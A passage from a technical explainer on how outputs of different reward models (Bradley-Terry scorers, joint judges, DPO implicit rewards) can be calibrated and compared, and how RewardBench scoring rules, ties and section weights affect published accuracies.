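| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 → 41.6 | 42.6 → 39.5 | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 → 41.5 | 40.4 → 39.0 | 65% |

The raw win rates, which Zhang and colleagues emphasise, rose in all four cases, but the length-controlled rates fell, so at least part of the apparent improvement probably comes from longer answers. The ability to represent cycles did not give the language model a clear advantage here.

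There is also a theoretical reason to expect little difference in many cases. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, maximising any increasing function of the win probability, such as the log-odds or the win probability itself, leads to the same best model, whoever the opponent is. This assumes the model can always write the best answer. If it can't, the choice of what to maximise can matter. Suppose model A always writes an answer with a score of 0, while model B writes one with a score of 2 in 60% of cases and −8 in the other 40%. B's average score is −2, so maximising the average score favours A, but B beats A about 53% of the time, so maximising the win probability favours B.

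Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that optimise win rates directly did worse in experiments than the theory suggests, because they are hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did. They recommend training with several random seeds, which may help a developer more than switching from win probabilities to log-odds.

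## Can scores from reward models with different heads and templates be compared?

Raw outputs from reward models with different heads and templates usually can't be compared directly. This matters when a developer combines several judges or picks one from a leaderboard, whereas tournaments and self-play take all their verdicts from one judge. A developer can convert most outputs to preference probabilities, and a benchmark can reduce them to an accuracy, but both conversions depend on choices that often aren't reported with the published scores.

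### What each output means

A Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only relative to another answer's score for the same prompt, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the predicted preferences. Suppose a scorer gives 9 and 7 to two answers to one prompt, and 3 and 1 to two answers to another. It predicts the same strength of preference in both pairs. A filter that keeps every answer above 5 would keep both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second, even if the answer that scored 3 is excellent. The scores may carry some information across prompts because one network computes them all, but the pairwise loss doesn't compare answers to different prompts. Anyone who wants a quality threshold has to test it against absolute ratings.

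A joint model's log-odds describe a pair of answers. Log-odds of 2 mean that raters are predicted to prefer the first answer about 88% of the time, whether both answers are good or both are terrible. If a pair of answers to another prompt also has log-odds of 2, the predicted preference is equally one-sided, but these scores can't be used to compare an answer from one pair with an answer from the other.

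A label-token judge's output is a probability computed from the logits of the two labels alone. The code may first divide both logits by a temperature. RLHFlow's sample code sets the temperature to 1. Raising it to 2 would halve the log-odds, which would change a probability of 0.77 to 0.65 but leave the winner the same.

A language model trained with DPO is also a reward model, although it has no reward head. The theory behind DPO starts from the policy that maximises a reward r with a penalty for moving away from the reference model π₀. As Dong and colleagues set it out, in slightly different notation, that policy is

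π(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · e^(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) adds up π₀ · e^(r/β) over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,a) = β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because there are too many possible answers. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to that prompt. The first term, which a developer can compute, is the *implicit reward*.

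The implicit reward measures how much training changed an answer's probability, so it is a poor guide to quality when comparing answers to different prompts. If the reference model answers "Canberra." with probability 0.9 when asked for Australia's capital, training can raise that probability to 1 at most. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward can't exceed 0.1 · log(1/0.9), or about 0.01, however good the answer is.

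| Output | Two answers to one prompt | Different prompts | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | The gap predicts the preference | Needs a check against absolute ratings | Compare gaps, after calibration |
| Joint log-odds | Predict the preference for this pair | Show only which pair is more one-sided | Average both orders, then calibrate |
| Label probability | Predicts the preference for this pair | Shows only which pair is more one-sided | Convert to log-odds at a known temperature, then as above |
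| DPO implicit reward | The gap predicts the preference | Not comparable, because Z(x) is unknown | Compare gaps with the right β and reference model, after calibration |

### Three models judge one pair

Suppose a developer wants to use three reward models together to choose between answers *a* and *b*. The first scores each answer separately. The second is a label-token judge, averaged over both orders of the answers. The third is a DPO model whose code returns log(π/π₀) without multiplying it by β = 0.1. Leaving out β doesn't change how a single model ranks answers, because β is positive.

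| Model | Output for *a* | Output for *b* | Log-odds of *a* over *b* | Probability that *a* wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scorer | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Joint judge | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| DPO model | −25 | −19 | −0.60 | 0.35 |

Two of the three models prefer *a*. If the developer averages the raw outputs, *a* gets −7.4 and *b* gets −5.8, so *b* wins. The DPO model alone determines this result, because its log-ratios add up over all the tokens in an answer and are much larger in magnitude than the other models' outputs. If the developer averages the probabilities instead, *a* gets 0.57.

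Differences in scale this large occur among real models. *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the inside of reward models, includes measurements of two models that score each answer separately. On pairs that test helpfulness, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 6.4 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 for ArmoRM. On pairs that test correctness, the gaps were 4.5 and 0.02. Averaging the two models' raw scores would almost always favor the answer that Skywork scored higher.

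The conversion to probabilities assumes that each model's log-odds are accurate, but a model can be overconfident. A developer can check this with human choices held out from training and fit one number, k, for each model:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(k · g),

where g is the model's log-odds of *a* over *b*, and k is the value that makes the held-out choices most probable. If k is 0.5 for the separate scorer and the DPO model and 1 for the joint judge, the three probabilities become 0.60, 0.66 and 0.43, with an average of 0.56. A positive k never changes which answer a single model prefers, so calibration leaves each model's accuracy alone and affects only its weight in the combination. A joint judge that runs in one order also needs an added constant, to absorb its average position bias.

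One value of k may not suit every kind of prompt. Skywork's average gap was 9.4 on safety pairs, about twice its average on correctness pairs. So the same gap may be more reliable in one category than in another, and a k fitted to chat could be wrong for code.

Calibration does not remove biases that the models share. Suppose all three learned from raters who liked long answers, and each adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer one. Averaging reduces the errors specific to each model but leaves the 0.5 intact. Calibration can also hide this bias, because if the held-out choices come from similar raters, the length bonus helps predict them and the probabilities look accurate.

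Shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but only 70% if they all make the same errors. The developer can estimate where a set of judges lies between these two cases by counting how often they are wrong on the same pairs.

A weak model can also make a combination worse than its best member. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined a Bradley-Terry scorer with a second model that rates several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Both started from Gemma 2B, and a larger reward model judged the results in place of humans. The combination worked well as a reward for reinforcement learning, but when used to pick the best of up to 405 answers, it did worse than the Bradley-Terry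 scorer alone. The paper attributes this to the weakness of the second model. A mismatch in scale could also have contributed, since Bradley-Terry scores and quality ratings have no common unit.

The same team then trained both heads on one shared network, which did better in both tests. The Bradley-Terry head alone performed about as well as the average of the two heads, so the benefit seems to have come from the shared training rather than from averaging their outputs.

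### What RewardBench does with different model types

Accuracy does not depend on the scale of a model's scores. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair as correct if the model scores the better answer higher than the worse one. Multiplying all the scores by 100, or adding a different constant for every prompt, does not change the accuracy. This helps because the tested models' scores had very different distributions. Few were bell-shaped, fewer were centred on zero, and none were both.

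The models still need different code. RewardBench has a settings file with an entry for each model, and its leaderboard distinguishes sequence classifiers, DPO models, generative judges and "custom classifiers", a category for architectures that need special handling. Each model runs in its own template, because a shared template would penalise models trained on a different one. The benchmark therefore compares complete systems, including their templates.

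#### The missing reference model

For DPO models, accuracy depends heavily on the reference model. Lambert and colleagues tested 14 such models with and without one, and leaving it out lowered average accuracy by 4.5 to 18 points. Without a reference model, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer, a sum of negative numbers, so each extra token lowers the score. With a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about chance.

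Some developers don't document which reference they used, and Lambert and colleagues give the Qwen chat models as an example. For three of these, removing the reference raised accuracy on ordinary chat by 25 to 36 points but lowered accuracy on hard chat by about 30. A poorly matched reference might explain the gain on ordinary chat, although answer length could also contribute. Either way, a low score for one of these models may reflect a fault in the evaluation.

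#### Order and ties

The published scoring rule assumes one number per answer. A joint judge needs two further rules, one for the order of the answers and one for ties. Take an extreme case, a judge that ignores the text and always gives the first answer a probability of 0.7. Its accuracy depends entirely on the rules:

| Order | Ties | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer always first | None occur | 100 |
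| Random | None occur | About 50 |
| Average of both orders | Half credit | 50 |
| Average of both orders | No credit | 0 |

RLHFlow's sample code averages over both answer orders and gives half credit for an exact tie, while the strict rule in the RewardBench paper gives none. The difference is probably small for a good judge, but exact ties do happen. The code loads the model in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant bits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so two slightly different logits can round to the same number.

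Small differences of this kind may explain why this judge has two sets of RewardBench scores. The scores RLHFlow released with the model are 0.3 points higher on chat than those in the paper by Dong and colleagues, 0.2 higher on reasoning, 0.1 lower on safety and the same on hard chat. The chat section has 358 pairs, so 0.3 points is one pair. The safety difference is also about one pair, and the reasoning difference could be as few as two. Rounding, a tie rule or another software version could each produce changes of this size, and neither set is clearly better.

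#### How the sections add up

RewardBench's overall score depends on how its parts are weighted. Maths and code count equally within the reasoning section, although there are 447 maths pairs and 984 code pairs. A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains test data from older preference collections and counts half as much as each of the others. Including it reduces the lead of Dong and colleagues' joint judge over their separate scorer from 2.5 points to 2.1, with scores of 85.7 and 83.6.

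The weights don't affect the ranking here, but they can in other comparisons. Tülu 2 70B, a DPO model, scores 76.1 overall, just behind a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral, at 76.9. Without Prior Sets, the section of older data, Tülu leads 79.0 to 77.3. It isn't obvious which ranking is fairer, because DPO models generally do badly on Prior Sets, and some of the classifiers that do well there were trained on the matching training sets. Some generative judges have no Prior Sets result, so the leaderboard averages their other four sections and lists that average alongside five-section scores.

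### Choosing among four answers

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the first benchmark. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The new prompts are more difficult, but some of the drop probably comes from models having three chances to prefer a wrong answer instead of one.

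A separate scorer needs four passes per prompt, one for each answer, and the answer with the highest score is chosen. Malik and colleagues tried asking generative judges either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each answer alone, and they report the better result for each model. This favours the judges slightly. If both methods were equally good and their errors independent, the gain from luck would be about 0.7 points for a judge with 75% accuracy. The true gain is probably smaller, since both methods are tested on the same prompts.

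A joint model trained on pairs doesn't fit either method. It could read all four answers in one prompt, but it never saw that template in training. It could instead compare the answers in pairs, but then someone has to choose how to combine the verdicts. The table shows how this choice affects two hypothetical judges, one that prefers the right answer to a wrong one in 90% of comparisons and one that guesses. It assumes that comparisons are independent and that wrong answers beat each other half the time.

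| Rule | 90% judge | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 81.0 | 25.0 |
| Single pass in random order | 79.2 | 25.0 |
| All pairs, most wins, ties broken at random | 81.0 | 25.0 |
| All pairs, no credit for a tie for first place | 72.9 | 12.5 |

Under the last rule, the right answer has to beat all three others, so the chance level falls to 12.5%. An eight-point difference between two published scores could therefore come from the tie rule alone. The number of model calls also varies. If each pair is read in both orders, a knockout takes six calls per prompt and the full comparison takes twelve.

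#### The domain with several right answers

The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", with several right answers and several wrong ones. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The other part depends on whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A good model should give "red" and "green" closer scores than "red" and "brown".

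This second test uses the sizes of the gaps, so it isn't as neutral as accuracy. Its result stays the same if we multiply all the scores by a positive number or add a constant, but other conversions can change it. Suppose a joint model compares "red", "green" and three wrong colours, which tie with each other. It gives "red" log-odds of 4 over "green" and 6 over each wrong colour, and it gives "green" log-odds of 2 over each wrong colour.

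If the developer scores each answer by its average log-odds, the spread between "red" and "green" is twice the margin between "green" and the wrong colours, and the model fails. If the developer uses the average win probability instead, the same pairwise verdicts give "red" 0.99, "green" 0.67 and each wrong colour 0.28. The margin is then 0.38 and the spread 0.33, so the model passes.

#### Changing the test set

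Other papers don't always use the whole benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because it doesn't suit the paper's setup, and sets aside 100 cases from each of the other domains to develop its method. This leaves 1,263 of the 1,865 cases for testing, and only 60 of those test following precise instructions. The judges see all four answers in shuffled order, and the paper reports the average of three runs. These choices are reasonable, but they mean the scores aren't directly comparable with those of Malik and colleagues.

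Dropping Ties can reverse a ranking. In the full results, LMUnit, a judge built on Llama 3.1 70B, scores 80.5, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer built on Qwen3 scores 78.4. Without Ties, LMUnit's average falls to 78.5 and the Skywork scorer's rises to 79.5.

### Does a higher score make a better reward model?

Even a fair comparison of accuracy may not identify the most useful model, but RewardBench 2 scores are a good guide to how well a model picks the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and the quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

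Benchmark scores were a weaker guide for reinforcement learning. Among 17 Bradley-Terry scorers trained for the study, those with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse language models, but from about 50 to 68 points, a higher score brought little further improvement. Some scorers with high benchmark scores produced poor language models because they started from a different base model than the language model being trained, or learned from a different set of prompts.

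*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after reinforcement learning. The 17 scorers that Malik and colleagues used for training all read answers separately, so their training runs can't show how well a joint judge's accuracy predicts its value as a reward.

### Comparing what happens inside

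With access to the weights, a developer can also compare how two models compute their scores. *reward-lens* does this for linear heads, where the score is r = w·h + b. The hidden state h is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block. Taking the dot product of each term with w splits the score into contributions, 65 of them in a 32-layer model.

This requires the same direction w for every input. A truly nonlinear head, such as the MLP in PairRM, has no such direction, and the library's documentation calls these heads incompatible with its method. One could substitute the slope of the score at a particular hidden state, but it changes from input to input, and the contributions might no longer add up to the score.

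ArmoRM is a borderline case. It computes 19 scores for different qualities, each with its own linear direction, and a small network sets their weights according to the prompt. For overall analyses, the library uses the plain average of the 19 directions, which only approximates the weighted combination ArmoRM uses on any given prompt.

Raw measurements of a model's internals have the same scale problem as raw scores. One experiment added a vector associated with agreement to the hidden state. For each unit added, Skywork's score rose by 1.002 and ArmoRM's by 0.0034, an apparent 300-fold difference in sensitivity. Dividing each increase by the model's average gap on helpfulness pairs reduces the difference to a factor of about four. The angle between the agreement vector and the reward direction doesn't depend on scale, and it suggests a difference of similar size, with cosines of 0.340 for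 Skywork and 0.074 for ArmoRM.

The library's experiments cover only separate scorers, but the same sum should work for a joint model with a linear head. Running both orders would split each component's contribution into preference and position bias, just as it does for the verdict. The constant b contributes only to the position bias. A label-token judge would need an adapter, because the library is built for sequence classifiers.

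Experiments that replace parts of the hidden states would need more care with a joint model. The library copies states from one answer's sequence to the other's, position by position. In a joint model, swapping two answers of different lengths moves most of the text to new positions, so the copied states would no longer line up.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to compare one reward model's published scores with another's:

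- **Input.** The exact template, including the tokens at the end, along with the tokenizer version, the length limit, the truncation rule and the number of pairs it affected.
- **Output.** Whether the number is a score, log-odds or a probability, and where the code reads it. A label-token judge also needs its temperature and the total probability of the two labels. A DPO model needs β and the exact reference model.
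- **Order.** Whether the judge ran in one order or both, how the code assigned positions, how it averaged the results and how often the verdict flipped.
- **Ties.** How many there were, and how much credit they received.
- **More than two answers.** Which pairs the judge compared, how the code combined the verdicts, and the number of calls.
- **Test set.** The benchmark version, the number of cases in each section, the weights and any cases left out. If the developer tried several prompts or settings, the report should give all the results.
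- **Calibration.** For probabilities, the data used to fit them and the fitted values.

Score comparisons would be easier to check if evaluators released the raw output for every pair, with the answers in both orders. Lambert and colleagues already publish the text and scores from their evaluation. With the raw outputs, readers can apply another tie rule, drop a section or change the weights without running the model again. They can also compare two models on the same pairs to test whether a small lead in accuracy is more than chance.
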